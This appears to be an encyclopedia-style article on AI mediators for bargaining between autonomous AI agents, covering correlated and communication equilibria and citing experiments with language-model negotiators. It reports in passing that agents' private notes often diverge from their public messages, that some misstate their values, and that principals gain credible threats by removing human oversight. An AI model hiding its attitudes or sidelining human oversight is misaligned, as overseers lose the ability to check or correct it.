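# AI mediators for negotiations between autonomous AI agents

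## What a mediator between AI agents is, and why their bargaining can fail

An AI mediator is a third-party AI system that helps other AI agents, each bargaining on somebody's behalf, reach an agreement. So far, such mediators exist mostly in theory papers and laboratory experiments. Economists and political scientists have long asked why people, firms and states miss deals that would have left all of them better off, and what an outsider could do about it. These questions have become practical for AI mediators because AI agents now do some of the bargaining.

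Take a clinic that wants a second-hand ultrasound scanner and a dealer that has one to sell. Each leaves the haggling to an AI agent. The clinic tells its agent to pay no more than $10,000, and the dealer tells its agent to take no less than $8,000. Any price in between suits both, but neither agent knows the other's limit. So the clinic's agent claims that it cannot go above $8,500, the dealer's agent claims that $9,500 is the floor, and after a few rounds they walk away from $2,000 of joint gain. A third system could have taken both limits in confidence, seen that they overlap and proposed $9,000. (Whether the agents would have told it the truth is a harder matter. If the clinic's agent expects the mediator to split the difference, it does better by reporting a limit of $9,000.)

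An agent is an AI system that chooses actions or makes offers in a negotiation, and its principal is the person, firm or state it acts for, here the clinic or the dealer. The disagreement point is what each side gets if they make no deal. In this case, the clinic keeps its money and the dealer keeps the scanner. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. Selling the scanner for $9,000 is a Pareto improvement over no deal because each side gains $1,000. Lowering the price from $9,000 to $8,700 is not, because the dealer loses the $300 that the clinic saves. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes from which no Pareto improvement is possible.

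A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. Suppose both agents must write down a price at the same moment, and the sale goes through at the midpoint if the clinic's figure is at least as high as the dealer's. If both write $9,000, that is an equilibrium, because the clinic's agent would lose the sale by writing less and pay more by writing more, and the reverse holds for the dealer's agent. But if the clinic's agent writes $7,000 and the dealer's writes $11,000, that is an equilibrium too. There is no sale, and to get one by changing only its own price, the clinic's agent would have to go $1,000 over its limit, or the dealer's agent $1,000 under its floor. So an outcome can be stable and still bad for everyone. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, give an example from before the bargaining starts, when two firms choose which AI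 models to send into a contract negotiation. In the only equilibrium, both send cheap models, one of them adds a market-price tool, and each earns 3.90. With strong models and no tool, they would earn 3.91 and 4.23.

The scanner example is invented, but a real trial had a similar set-up. In December 2025, Anthropic ran a trial, described in its *Project Deal*, in which copies of its model Claude traded real belongings on behalf of office staff, from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls. NDTV reported that 69 employees took part, each with $100 to spend. Claude first interviewed them about what they would sell and the lowest price they would take, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*. The agents struck 186 deals, but that figure doesn't show how many pairs failed to reach a deal even though their price limits overlapped.

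### Why a costly fight leaves room for a deal

The clinic and the dealer can walk away, but other disputes end in something worse, such as a lawsuit, a price war or a real war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why two sides fight a war that harms them both instead of agreeing beforehand to the settlement they will eventually reach.

In his example, two parties can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. If they do not agree, each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each on average. Neither should accept less than $30, and any split from $31/$69 to $69/$31 is better for both than fighting.

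A difference in strength shifts this range but doesn't eliminate it. If one party has a 70% chance of winning, fighting is worth $50 to it and $10 to the other. The stronger party will then accept no less than $50, and the weaker one will let it have up to $90. The range is still $40 wide, which is the total the two would lose by fighting. In general, if A wins with probability p, and the costs of fighting are c_A and c_B as fractions of the prize, both sides prefer any share for A between p − c_A and p + c_B to fighting. This result assumes that the prize can be divided and that neither party likes to gamble.

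Fearon's arithmetic about states carries over to AI agents if the agent weighs costs as its principal would, which is not guaranteed. He set aside wars started by irrational leaders and wars in which leaders gain the benefits while others suffer the losses. Similar problems can arise with AI agents. An agent may misjudge its position, or its instructions may reward winning without counting legal fees. A mediator can do little in these cases because the agent may actually prefer fighting to settling.

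*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "conflict" for all such failures, meaning any outcome off the Pareto frontier among agents whose goals partly overlap and partly clash. By this definition, the lost scanner sale and a lake that everyone overfishes are both conflicts.

### Four reasons for missing it

Fearon found three explanations for why bargaining can fail even between rational parties, though he thought one of them was weak. Research on AI agents suggests a fourth.

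The first reason bargaining can fail is that one side has private information and a reason to misstate it. Suppose the dealer's agent thinks the clinic's limit is equally likely to be $8,500 or $10,000, and can make one final offer. Asking $8,500 guarantees a gain of $500, while asking $10,000 gains $2,000 half the time, or $1,000 on average. So a competent agent asks $10,000, and half the time it loses a sale that both sides wanted. The clinic can't prevent this by stating its limit, since it would claim $8,500 even if its limit were $10,000. Private information can also lead to a fight. If both parties in the $100 example are certain of winning, each values the fight at $80 and no split can satisfy them both. With these costs, a deal is possible only if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 140% or less. Fearon argues that rational parties with the same evidence should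 reach the same estimate, so the gap must come from something that one side knows and has reason to hide or exaggerate.

Hammond and colleagues argue that more capable AI agents may not avoid these failures, because the failures come from incentives. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment consistent with this. Groups of three traded coloured chips whose value to each player was private, and the researchers compared the gains with the best allocation that someone who knew every valuation could have found. Purpose-built statistical agents did best, achieving 74–80% of the possible gains by making greedy offers that the others often refused. In the version with three colours, language models reached 62% and humans 59%. The language models dated from 2024, so their score is weak evidence about current ones.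 The statistical agents' result is more informative, because they were optimising and still missed a fifth or more of the possible gains.

Bargaining can also fail because the parties can't commit to keeping a deal. Suppose A and B have $100 to divide this year and another $100 next year, with no court to enforce an agreement. A fight costs each of them $20, and whoever wins a fight this year takes both sums. A has a 70% chance of winning now, but B is growing stronger, and A's chance will drop to 10% next year. Fighting now is worth $120 to A and $40 to B on average. A deal that gives A $140 and B $60 is better for both, but B would have to pay $40 of A's share next year. By then A would expect to lose money by fighting, so B would have no reason to pay. A can foresee this, and will fight now because even all of this year's $100 is less than the $120 it expects from fighting. Fearon attributes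 preventive war to this inability to commit rather than to the shift in power itself.

Fearon (1995) doubted that indivisible stakes explain why bargaining fails. A throne or an exclusive licence cannot be split, but side payments, trades across issues or a lottery can usually make a compromise possible. Mafia families, he notes, have shared out construction contracts by lot. Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. In the $100 example, a coin toss for the whole sum is worth $50 to each party, while a fight is worth $30. But once the coin has landed, the loser has nothing and can still expect $30 from a fight, and the parties have no way to hold the loser to the result.

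The fourth reason is that there may be several acceptable outcomes and no agreed way to choose between them, which can happen even with full information and no temptation to cheat. Madmon and Tennenholtz describe two firms that must pick a format for their negotiating agents to talk in. Free-form language gives the firms payoffs of 5 and 3, a structured format gives them 3 and 5, and a mismatch gives each of them −2. Either format works if both firms use it, but if they choose separately, one equilibrium has each of them randomising. They then mismatch slightly more than half the time, and each firm's expected payoff is 11/12, well below the 3 that even the less favoured firm gets from a common format.

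Something like this seems to have happened in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), where two agents using a small language model (Gemma3-12B) negotiated how to divide road space between self-driving and human-driven cars. They had five rounds, and each round of delay cut the value of the result by 10%. If they failed to agree, a formula based on traffic density divided the road. They agreed in 750 of 1,080 trials, or 69.4%. In the other 330, they got the formula's split at about two-thirds of its value, when they could have agreed on the same split in the first round and lost nothing. Agreement was rarer when the two kinds of traffic were equally dense, which is odd because an equal split looks like the obvious answer in that case. Agents instructed to be fair generally agreed more often than pairs in which both were told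 to maximise their share.

### What changes when the bargainers are software

Some features of AI agents should help. One program can in principle read another's code, or run it on test inputs, before relying on its promise, which directly addresses the commitment problem. Hammond and colleagues add that an AI system could bind itself to erase what it learns in a negotiation, which no human can reliably do, so another agent might show it a secret that it would otherwise guard. As of early 2025, they knew of no practical use of code-reading between agents. Code-reading is also difficult with neural networks, because having the code and weights is far from understanding what the system will do.

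Another difference is that both agents may be copies of the same model, as in Project Deal, so each can use its own reasoning as a decent guide to the other's. Some decision theorists hold that an agent facing a near-copy should expect it to make the same choice, and should cooperate for that reason. This similarity may help two agents settle on the same one of several good outcomes. It helps much less with private information, because each agent's price limit is in its instructions, which differ even when the model is the same.

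Fast agents can try far more packages of terms than human negotiators could, but they can also lock themselves into demands before anyone has looked at the alternatives. When each side gains by committing before the other, the result is a commitment race. Hammond and colleagues point out that a threat is more credible when no human can step in to cancel it, and that a principal who wants credible threats therefore has a reason to remove humans from the process.

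The information problem is worse when agents' public messages don't reveal their private attitudes. Zhou and colleagues had their agents write a private note with every public message. The note and message showed the same attitude in only 44.5% of turns, although the numbers demanded in them were often identical. Agents also can't count on each other's goodwill, since language-model agents often defect in one-shot dilemmas.

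### The powers of a mediator

How much a mediator can do about any of this depends on what the agents hand over to it.

| Power | In the scanner sale, the mediator... | What the agents give up |
|---|---|---|
| Pass messages | takes each limit privately and tells both agents only whether the limits overlap | some private information |
| Recommend | proposes $9,000, perhaps with a service contract added | nothing binding, since either may refuse |
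| Act | places the bid for any agent that delegates to it, by a rule known in advance | the choice of move |
| Verify | checks that the dealer's agent will release the scanner once the clinic has paid | access to code, instructions or hardware |
| Enforce | sets the price and makes both sides honour it | the right to refuse |

Private reports to a mediator can help with hidden information, and two firms may need only a recommendation to agree on a message format. Commitment problems require stronger measures: delegation, verification or enforcement. These measures are only roughly in order of strength, since an agent might let a mediator bid for it but object to having its instructions inspected.

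Each agent may decline to use a mediator, unlike an arbitrator, whose decision binds the parties. This limits what a mediator can achieve, because it must offer every party at least as much as that party would get without it. Madmon and Tennenholtz use the word mediator more broadly, but their contract example illustrates the limit. If a platform banned the market-price tool, the two firms' combined payoff would rise from 7.80 to 8.47, but the payoff of the firm that had been using the tool would fall from 3.90 to 3.85. A platform with authority over both firms could impose the ban anyway. A mediator in the narrower sense would have to arrange compensation for the losing firm to get it to agree.

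A mediator can do more if it can offer payments. In the message-format example, Madmon and Tennenholtz let the mediator promise the first firm a bonus worth 6 if it chooses free-form language and the other firm does not. The first firm now does best with free-form language whatever the other firm does, the other firm chooses it too, and the mediator never has to pay. The mediator must still have the money, and the firms must believe it would pay.

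### How agents meet in late 2026

Much of the communication by AI agents uses two open standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, connects agents to one another. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) describes an A2A exchange. One agent fetches the other's "Agent Card", a file at a standard web address that lists what the other agent offers and how to log in. The first agent then sends a message, and the other either answers or opens a task with its own identifier. The task can pause until more input arrives, so the agents can haggle partway through. The first agent sees only what the other chooses to return, not its reasoning or memory.

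According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1*, version 1.0 of A2A was frozen in March 2026, and the project moved in August to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also houses MCP. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) claims backing from more than 150 organisations and live use in supply chains and financial services. Backing a standard takes less effort than using it, however, and Rijo's count in November found only 5 of 22 AI firms using A2A.

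AI agents already bargain in a few places. In advertising, a publisher's selling agent can list responding to deal proposals as one of its skills, and a buying agent can open a task with it. Agents also negotiate supplier contracts, and PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes companies still working out how much authority to give them. *AI Journey. ИИ-агенты впервые заключили сделку* (Осипов, 2026) reports that a Russian and an Indian agent made Russia's first cross-border deal between two AI agents in late November.

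The standards do little to make such bargains good. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, an engineer at the data company Eon reported that A2A did not carry the identity of the person asking or enough information about an answer's origins for someone else to check it, both of which would be useful to a mediator. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) make a broader point in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*: A2A and MCP cover transport and discovery, but neither guarantees an efficient outcome or rules out manipulation. They tested two language models, with 30 trials per condition. The models reached a deal about 97% and 93% of the time when they could talk freely, and both reached one 100% of the time when offers had a fixed format.

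Albayaydh and Zhao also tested honesty with an auction whose rules make it best for every bidder to state its true value. One model did so in every trial, while the other bid close to its true value but matched it exactly in only 3.3% of trials. The item still went to the right bidder each time, so the inaccurate bids did no harm. They could do harm in a negotiation like the scanner sale, where a mediator has to work out from two reported limits whether a deal is possible. If the limits overlap only narrowly, a small misstatement on each side can hide the overlap.

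## Recommending actions: correlated equilibrium

A mediator that can only recommend actions cannot enforce its advice. The advice can still change what agents do, because each recommendation is also a clue to what the other agents will do. A correlated equilibrium is a plan for giving such advice in which each agent does best by following its recommendation if the others follow theirs. Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1974 and later illustrated it with the game of Chicken in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987).

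The mediator announces a list of possible outcomes and the probability of each. It then draws one outcome at random and privately tells each agent only its own recommended action. *The Power of Mediation in an Extended El Farol Game* (Mitsche, Saad and Saia, 2013) uses a definition in which every player knows the probabilities but only the mediator sees which outcome was drawn.

### Advice in a game of Chicken

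Suppose agents A and B are negotiating over a block of computing time, and each can yield or hold firm. If both hold firm, they reach no deal. The payoffs are Aumann's, with agent A's listed first.

| | B yields | B holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **A holds firm** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Without a mediator, there are three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one agent holds firm and the other yields, but the agents have no basis for choosing which of them should yield. In the third, each yields with probability 2/3. Against such an opponent, the expected payoff is 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2 = 14/3 (about 4.67) for yielding and 2/3 × 7 = 14/3 for holding firm, so neither agent gains by changing. One time in nine, they both hold firm and get nothing.

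A mediator now chooses among the other three outcomes with probability 1/3 each. An agent that hears "hold firm" knows that the other heard "yield", so it gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. An agent that hears "yield" knows only that the other is equally likely to yield or hold firm. It gets (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average by obeying and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 by holding firm. Both agents therefore obey, and each gets (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5 on average.

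The general condition is one inequality for every recommendation and every way of disobeying it. Let p(a, x) be the probability that the mediator recommends action a to an agent and x to the others, and let u(a, x) be that agent's payoff if everyone obeys. For every action a that the mediator might recommend, and every alternative b,

Σₓ p(a, x) × [u(a, x) − u(b, x)] ≥ 0.

The sum covers every combination of recommendations the other agents might have received. When an agent is told to "yield", the sum is 1/3 × (6 − 7) + 1/3 × (2 − 0) = 1/3, which is above the required minimum of 0, so the condition holds.

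The mediator can use that room to tell both agents to yield more often. But the more often it does so, the more an agent told to yield can expect the other to yield too, which makes holding firm more tempting. At the limit, both yield half the time and each of the lopsided outcomes occurs a quarter of the time. An agent told to yield then expects the other to yield with probability 2/3, and its expected payoff is 14/3 whether it obeys or not. Each agent's average payoff under this plan is 5.25.

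All this depends on keeping the recommendations private. If both agents could see that the mediator had told both of them to yield, each would hold firm to try to get 7. A public draw can only pick among Nash equilibria, and no mixture of the three equilibria gives both agents more than 14/3. Tossing a public coin to decide who yields gives each agent only 4.5 on average, which is worse than playing the random equilibrium without a mediator.

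Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2012), in *On the Value of Correlation*, use two ratios to measure the value of advice. The mediation value compares the best total payoff under a correlated equilibrium with the best total under a Nash equilibrium. The enforcement value compares the best possible total with the best under a correlated equilibrium. In this game of Chicken, the ratios are 10.5 to 9.33 and 12 to 10.5, so advice achieves a little under half of what an arbitrator could add by ordering both agents to yield. Mitsche and colleagues found that both ratios can grow without limit in a different game, where each person in a crowd decides whether to go to a bar that is unpleasant when nearly empty or packed.

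### Choosing a common message format

Some problems are easier because every outcome the mediator would recommend is already a Nash equilibrium. One is the choice of message format that Madmon and Tennenholtz describe, where the two firms prefer different formats but both lose from a mismatch. The mediator can toss a fair coin to choose between free-form language and the structured format, then recommend the same one to both firms. If the other firm obeys, a firm gets 5 or 3 by obeying and −2 by disobeying. When both obey, each gets 4 on average, compared with 11/12 when they randomise separately.

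The promised bonus in the previous section also removed the mismatch, but it always led to the first firm's favourite format. The coin favours neither firm and costs nothing. The firms don't strictly need a mediator, because any random number that both can see and neither can influence would do.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether copies of the same model can coordinate without communicating. Each of 13 language models played one-shot games and was told that it was playing against a copy of itself. A score of 0 meant the worst symmetric equilibrium, 1 the best joint outcome and −1 the worst joint outcome. Copies did well where they had to choose the same action. Where they had to choose different ones, several small open-weight models scored below −0.5, because both copies reasoned to the same choice. In Chicken, most of the small models scored near zero.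 The two larger commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did much better in both kinds of game, though GPT-5.6 Luna got only about halfway to the best outcome in a game like the message-format one.

So an outside signal would help weak models most, at least when they play against copies of themselves. The test doesn't cover agents from different makers, which can't rely on thinking alike.

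### Finding the best plan

The obedience inequalities are linear in the probabilities, so finding the best plan for a small game is a linear programme, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. In Chicken, let y be the probability that the mediator tells both agents to yield, s that it tells only A to hold firm, t that it tells only B to hold firm, and c that it tells both to hold firm. The inequalities reduce to y ≤ 2s, y ≤ 2t, s ≥ 2c and t ≥ 2c. The total payoff is 12y + 9s + 9t, which equals 9 + 3y − 9c because the probabilities add up to 1. The first two inequalities keep y at or below 1/2, so the total cannot exceed 10.5, and the plan that gives each agent 5.25 reaches it.

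The best Nash equilibrium is harder to find. The agents randomise independently, so the probability of each outcome is a product of unknowns and the problem is no longer linear. For two players, finding the best equilibrium is NP-complete, so every known method can become impractically slow as the game grows.

A fast AI mediator could solve a new programme whenever the payoffs changed, and do so for thousands of pairs of agents at once. Large groups are harder because the table grows exponentially with the number of agents. With ten agents and five actions each, it has almost ten million cells. The algorithms in *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (2023) also take time that grows exponentially with the number of players.

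### Negotiations with many moves

Negotiations proceed through offers and counter-offers, so a mediator must choose when to give its advice. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, give an example. Player 1 can walk away, leaving 3 for each player, or continue to a round in which one player gets 7 and the other 2 if they coordinate, and both get nothing if they don't. If the mediator gives all its advice at the start, player 1 will never follow a plan to continue and take 2, since it would get 3 by walking away. But if the mediator waits until player 1 has decided to continue and then tosses a coin to choose who gets 7, each player can expect 4.5, so player 1 does better by continuing than by walking away.

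Giving advice move by move also lets a mediator deter disobedience, because it can stop advising an agent that has disobeyed. In *Correlation in Extensive-Form Games*, Farina, Ling and colleagues (2019) computed the best plans of this kind for two games. One was a tiny version of Battleship with three squares, one ship and two shots per player, in which a player lost twice as many points for losing a ship as it gained for sinking one. In the best Nash equilibrium, both ships survive with probability 1/9. A mediator raises that probability to 5/18, mostly by advising players to miss on purpose. If a player tries to hit the other ship instead and misses, the mediator next tells the opponent to shoot at the square it had recommended for that player's ship.

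Their other game was a negotiation in which a smuggler offers a sheriff a bribe not to inspect the cargo. When the smuggler could load up to five illegal items and make one offer, the best plan gave the two of them 2.28 and 1.26. A preliminary offer with no direct effect on the payoffs raised this to 8 and 2. The mediator used the preliminary offer as a password. A smuggler who had loaded more than the mediator advised got no further advice, had to guess what to offer, and risked an inspection if the guess was wrong. (The example also shows that the best plan for the parties at the table may be a bad one for everybody else.)

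For two players and no chance events, finding the best move-by-move plan still takes only a linear programme of manageable size relative to the game. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, show that with more players and chance events, deciding whether any plan reaches a given total is NP-complete. If the mediator must reveal each player's whole strategy at the start, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which experts believe to be harder still. Even the manageable cases can be too large to solve in practice. Farina and colleagues could not solve a version of Battleship on a six-square board, which had 111 million variables, using a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory.

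Much of this difficulty comes from assuming that the mediator only sends messages. *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2022) proves that a mediator that can also receive and remember the players' messages can find the best plan in time polynomial in the size of the game. An AI mediator could easily keep such a record. However, the size of the game is the number of ways it can unfold, which is 10²⁰ for a negotiation with ten possible offers in each of 20 rounds. For open-ended bargaining in ordinary language, a mediator would have to work with a simplified model of the negotiation, and its advice might not hold in the real one.

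### Where recommendations fail

No recommendation can make an agent choose a dominated action, meaning one that does worse than some alternative whatever the others do. For such an action, every term in the obedience inequality is negative or zero, so the inequality can hold only if the mediator never recommends it. In Aumann's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. Tossing a coin to decide who defects would give each player 3 on average, but the player told to cooperate knows that the other will defect and can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting too. Cooperating is dominated, so the only correlated equilibrium is for both to defect, and agents need something stronger than recommendations, such as delegation, to escape it. The two firms that sent cheap models into a contract negotiation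 were in the same position, because the cheap model was better for each firm whatever the other did.

Repetition can change this. Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) studied language models that each advise many clients. They proved that in repeated games, this shared advice can sustain cooperation even though clients can't tell which model advised their opponents.

Recommendations also add nothing in two-player games of pure conflict, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Forges and Ray report the same for a standard model of firms choosing how much to produce.

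Even where advice can help, the agents must agree on a plan, and many plans satisfy the inequalities. "A always holds firm and B always yields" is a correlated equilibrium, and so is the reverse, so the agents may end up bargaining over the mediator's plan instead of over the computing time. Either agent can refuse to take part, so a plan must give each at least what it expects to get without a mediator. A range of plans meets this condition if both expect 14/3. But if A is confident of getting 7 without a mediator, it will reject even the plan that gives both agents 5.25.

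A plan can be bad even if agents obey it. In Chicken, a mediator could tell both agents to hold firm with probability 1/5 and recommend each of the two lopsided outcomes with probability 2/5. Neither agent would gain by disobeying, but each would average only 3.6, about one point less than in the random equilibrium without a mediator. Mitsche and colleagues cite work showing that in larger games the damage from a badly designed mediator has no upper limit.

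Each agent also has to believe that the other will obey. Under the plan that gives each agent 5, "hold firm" is worth following only if the other agent follows "yield" at least two-thirds of the time. People obey at rates close to that threshold. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, had people play Chicken with private recommendations. According to Forges and Ray, the players followed about 75% of recommendations from plans that satisfied the inequalities and 53% from plans that did not. AI agents don't always obey either. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, note that the observed choices of people and AI models don't satisfy every inequality exactly, and propose a looser version of correlated equilibrium that allows each player a small gain from disobeying.

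Finally, the mediator has to know the payoffs. The plan that gives each agent 5.25 works only if holding firm against an agent that yields is worth no more than 7. If it is really worth 7.1 to A, A does better to hold firm when told to yield, and the plan fails. The plan that gives each agent 5 works as long as that payoff is no more than 8, so a mediator unsure of its figures might sensibly choose it, even though each agent gets 0.25 less.

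A mediator could instead learn from results. In *Learning to Mediate Equilibrium Selection in LLM Games*, Liu, Riemer and colleagues trained a mediator by reinforcement learning on the players' overall welfare, without access to the players' internal workings. This approach requires someone to measure that welfare, and in a negotiation the best source may be the agents themselves, which can have good reasons to misstate it.

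## Collecting private reports: what a mediator without enforcement power can achieve

Whether agents report their payoffs honestly depends on how the mediator will use their reports, so the mediator announces a rule in advance. A rule is incentive compatible if each party does best by reporting truthfully.

Splitting the difference in the scanner sale is not incentive compatible, because the clinic's agent gains by understating its limit and the dealer's agent gains by overstating its floor. Suppose the limit and the floor are each equally likely to be anywhere from $8,000 to $10,000, and the mediator proposes the midpoint of the two reports if the clinic's is at least as high as the dealer's. In one equilibrium, a clinic with a limit of $10,000 reports $9,500, a dealer with a floor of $8,000 reports $8,500, and the mediator proposes $9,000.

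The mediator could do the shading itself. It would ask for the true figures, adjust them exactly as the agents would have done, and propose the same $9,000. A lie would now only make the mediator adjust the wrong figure, which is no better for the agent than shading badly under the old rule. The revelation principle rests on this idea. If agents can reach a result in equilibrium by exchanging messages, with a mediator or with each other, they can also reach it by reporting honestly to a mediator and then following its advice. *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) describes the procedure. Each player tells the mediator its type, which is any private information it has that affects payoffs. The mediator draws a set of actions by a rule that depends on the reported types, and tells each player only its own action. The players then act. Finding the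 most that a mediator could achieve therefore requires searching only among rules of this kind.

An outcome that such a rule can sustain is a communication equilibrium, a concept that Roger Myerson and Françoise Forges developed in the 1980s. It adds a round of private reports to correlated equilibrium. Let U(t; r, d) be what an agent of type t expects if it reports type r and responds to the mediator's advice in manner d, while the others are honest and obedient. The condition is

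U(t; t, obey) ≥ U(t; r, d) for every t, r and d.

This is more demanding than checking for lies and disobedience separately, because an agent may lie and then disobey. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) calls this a double deviation.

### Strong and weak parties

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) uses this approach to study disputes between states, which no outsider can force to settle. In its model, two parties contest a prize. Each is strong with probability q and weak otherwise, and knows only its own strength. A fight shrinks the prize to a fraction θ of its value. Parties of equal strength each expect half of what remains, while a strong party expects a larger share p against a weak one. The mediator has no money, no information of its own and no power to enforce a settlement. If either party rejects the mediator's proposal, they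 fight.

In a simple example, two parties dispute a $100 prize, and a fight would destroy $30 of it (θ = 0.7). Each party has an even chance of being strong (q = 1/2), and a strong party always beats a weak one (p = 1). Fighting gives a strong party $70 against a weak opponent and $35 against a strong one. It gives a weak party $35 against a weak opponent and nothing against a strong one.

An equal split doesn't work here, because a strong party expects (70 + 35)/2 = $52.50 from fighting. Without any information about strength, the best fixed proposal is $70 for one party and $30 for the other, which fails whenever the party that would get $30 is strong. That keeps the peace half the time. The best mediator takes private reports and follows this rule:

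| Reports | Mediator's response |
|---|---|
| Both weak | proposes $50 each |
| One strong, one weak | proposes $70 for the strong party and $30 for the weak one with probability 5/8, and $50 each with probability 3/8 |
| Both strong | proposes $50 each with probability 1/2, and otherwise quits, so that they fight |

A weak party gains nothing on average by claiming to be strong. If it is honest, it gets $50 against a weak opponent and 5/8 × 30 + 3/8 × 50 = $37.50 against a strong one, an average of $43.75. If it bluffs, it gets 5/8 × 70 + 3/8 × 50 = $62.50 against a weak opponent. Against a strong one, it gets $50 half the time and nothing when the mediator quits, an average of $25. Bluffing therefore also averages $43.75. If the mediator never quit, bluffing would average $56.25, and a weak party would have a reason to bluff.

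A strong party must be willing to accept what the mediator proposes. It is willing to accept $70, because fighting would win it no more. When the proposal is $50, it has to estimate how likely its opponent is to be weak. The chance of facing a weak opponent and getting this proposal is 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/16, and the chance of facing a strong one and getting it is 1/2 × 1/2 = 4/16. The opponent is therefore weak with probability 3/7, and fighting is worth 3/7 × 70 + 4/7 × 35 = $50, the same as accepting. A double deviation, in which a strong party claims to be weak and then fights regardless, doesn't pay either. It yields $52.50, the same as reporting honestly and accepting the mediator's proposals.

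If everyone is honest and accepts, a fight breaks out only when both parties are strong and the mediator quits. That happens 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 of the time, so the chance of peace is 7/8.

### Why the mediator hides weakness

The $50 proposal to a strong and a weak party works only because the strong one can't tell that its opponent is weak. If it could, it would demand $70. A mediator that hid nothing would have to give the strong party $70 whenever it faced a weak one, which would make bluffing more attractive. To keep weak parties honest, the mediator would have to quit 4/5 of the time when both parties claimed to be strong. Honesty and bluffing would then each be worth $40 to a weak party, and the chance of peace would fall to 80%.

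Parties that talk directly and honestly can do no better than this, because a weak party has to reveal its weakness to its opponent. Even reaching 80% requires a public coin toss, or something equivalent, to decide when the talks break down. Hörner and colleagues also show that the parties can't match the mediator by lying at random, but their proof covers only simple protocols. They leave open whether unlimited rounds of talk would help.

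An arbitrator wouldn't need to hide anything. It would give the strong party $62.50 in every mixed pair and enforce that decision, even though the strong party would then know that it could have won $70 by fighting. The mediator can't impose $62.50, but it gives the strong party the same amount on average by proposing $70 five times in eight and $50 the rest of the time. Both parties' expected payoffs and the chance of peace are the same under the two systems. Hörner and colleagues prove that this holds throughout their model, because the arbitrator's figure always lies between an equal split and what the strong party could win by fighting. The model leaves out the commitment problem by assuming that a deal lasts once both parties accept it, so the result doesn't mean that enforcement is useless in general.

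With these payoffs, the mediator has an advantage over direct talk only if each party's chance of being strong is between 40% and about 57%. Above that range, a strong party is likely enough to meet another strong party that it will accept an equal split without help. Below it, weak parties are so tempted to bluff that the mediator's best rule is either to propose $70/$30 to a mixed pair or to quit. The mediator hides nothing under that rule, so direct talk can match it.

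Hörner and colleagues find another use for secrecy when fighting would do great damage compared with what a strong party could gain by it. In that case, the mediator must sometimes propose unequal splits to two weak parties. Otherwise, a strong party could pose as weak, see an equal split, infer that its opponent was weak and attack.

All this concerns private information about strength, which affects what both sides would get from a fight. Hörner and colleagues note that earlier work by Fey and Ramsay found no advantage for mediation when the parties' only secrets are their own costs of fighting. One side's costs don't change what the other would win, so a mediator gains nothing by hiding them.

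### The laboratory test

In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) tested the theory at Columbia University with almost the same game. They ran 12 sessions with 12 people each, most of them students. A player's chance of being strong was 1/2 in half the sessions and 1/3 in the others. Players spent 20 rounds sending messages directly to their opponents and then making demands, and another 20 reporting to a computer that ran the optimal rule. The rule was shown on a screen throughout. In further rounds, participants took turns as the mediator.

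| Chance of peace | Half are strong | A third are strong |
|---|---|---|
| Best mediator, in theory | 87.5% | 77.8% |
| Best direct talk with a public coin, in theory | 80% | 77.8% |
| Direct talk, in the lab | 57% | 49% |
| Computer mediator, in the lab | 55% | 46% |
| Human mediator, in the lab | 50% | 40% |

The promise of secrecy made weak players more honest. When half the players were strong, the share of weak players who admitted to being weak rose from 31% in direct talk to 57% with the computer. When a third were strong, it rose from 30% to 64%. But peace was no more common than in direct talk.

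The main problem in the sessions with an even chance was that strong players who had reported honestly rejected more than a third of the proposals to split equally. They had some reason to, because the optimal rule leaves a strong party exactly indifferent between accepting $50 and fighting, so even a little dishonesty makes fighting the better choice. If 10% of weak parties bluff, a strong party offered $50 is slightly more likely to be facing a weak opponent, and fighting is worth about $50.28. If all strong parties reject equal splits, the chance of peace drops from 87.5% to 56%, even if everyone reports honestly. Casella and colleagues prove that this sudden drop occurs whenever the best rule depends on hiding weakness.

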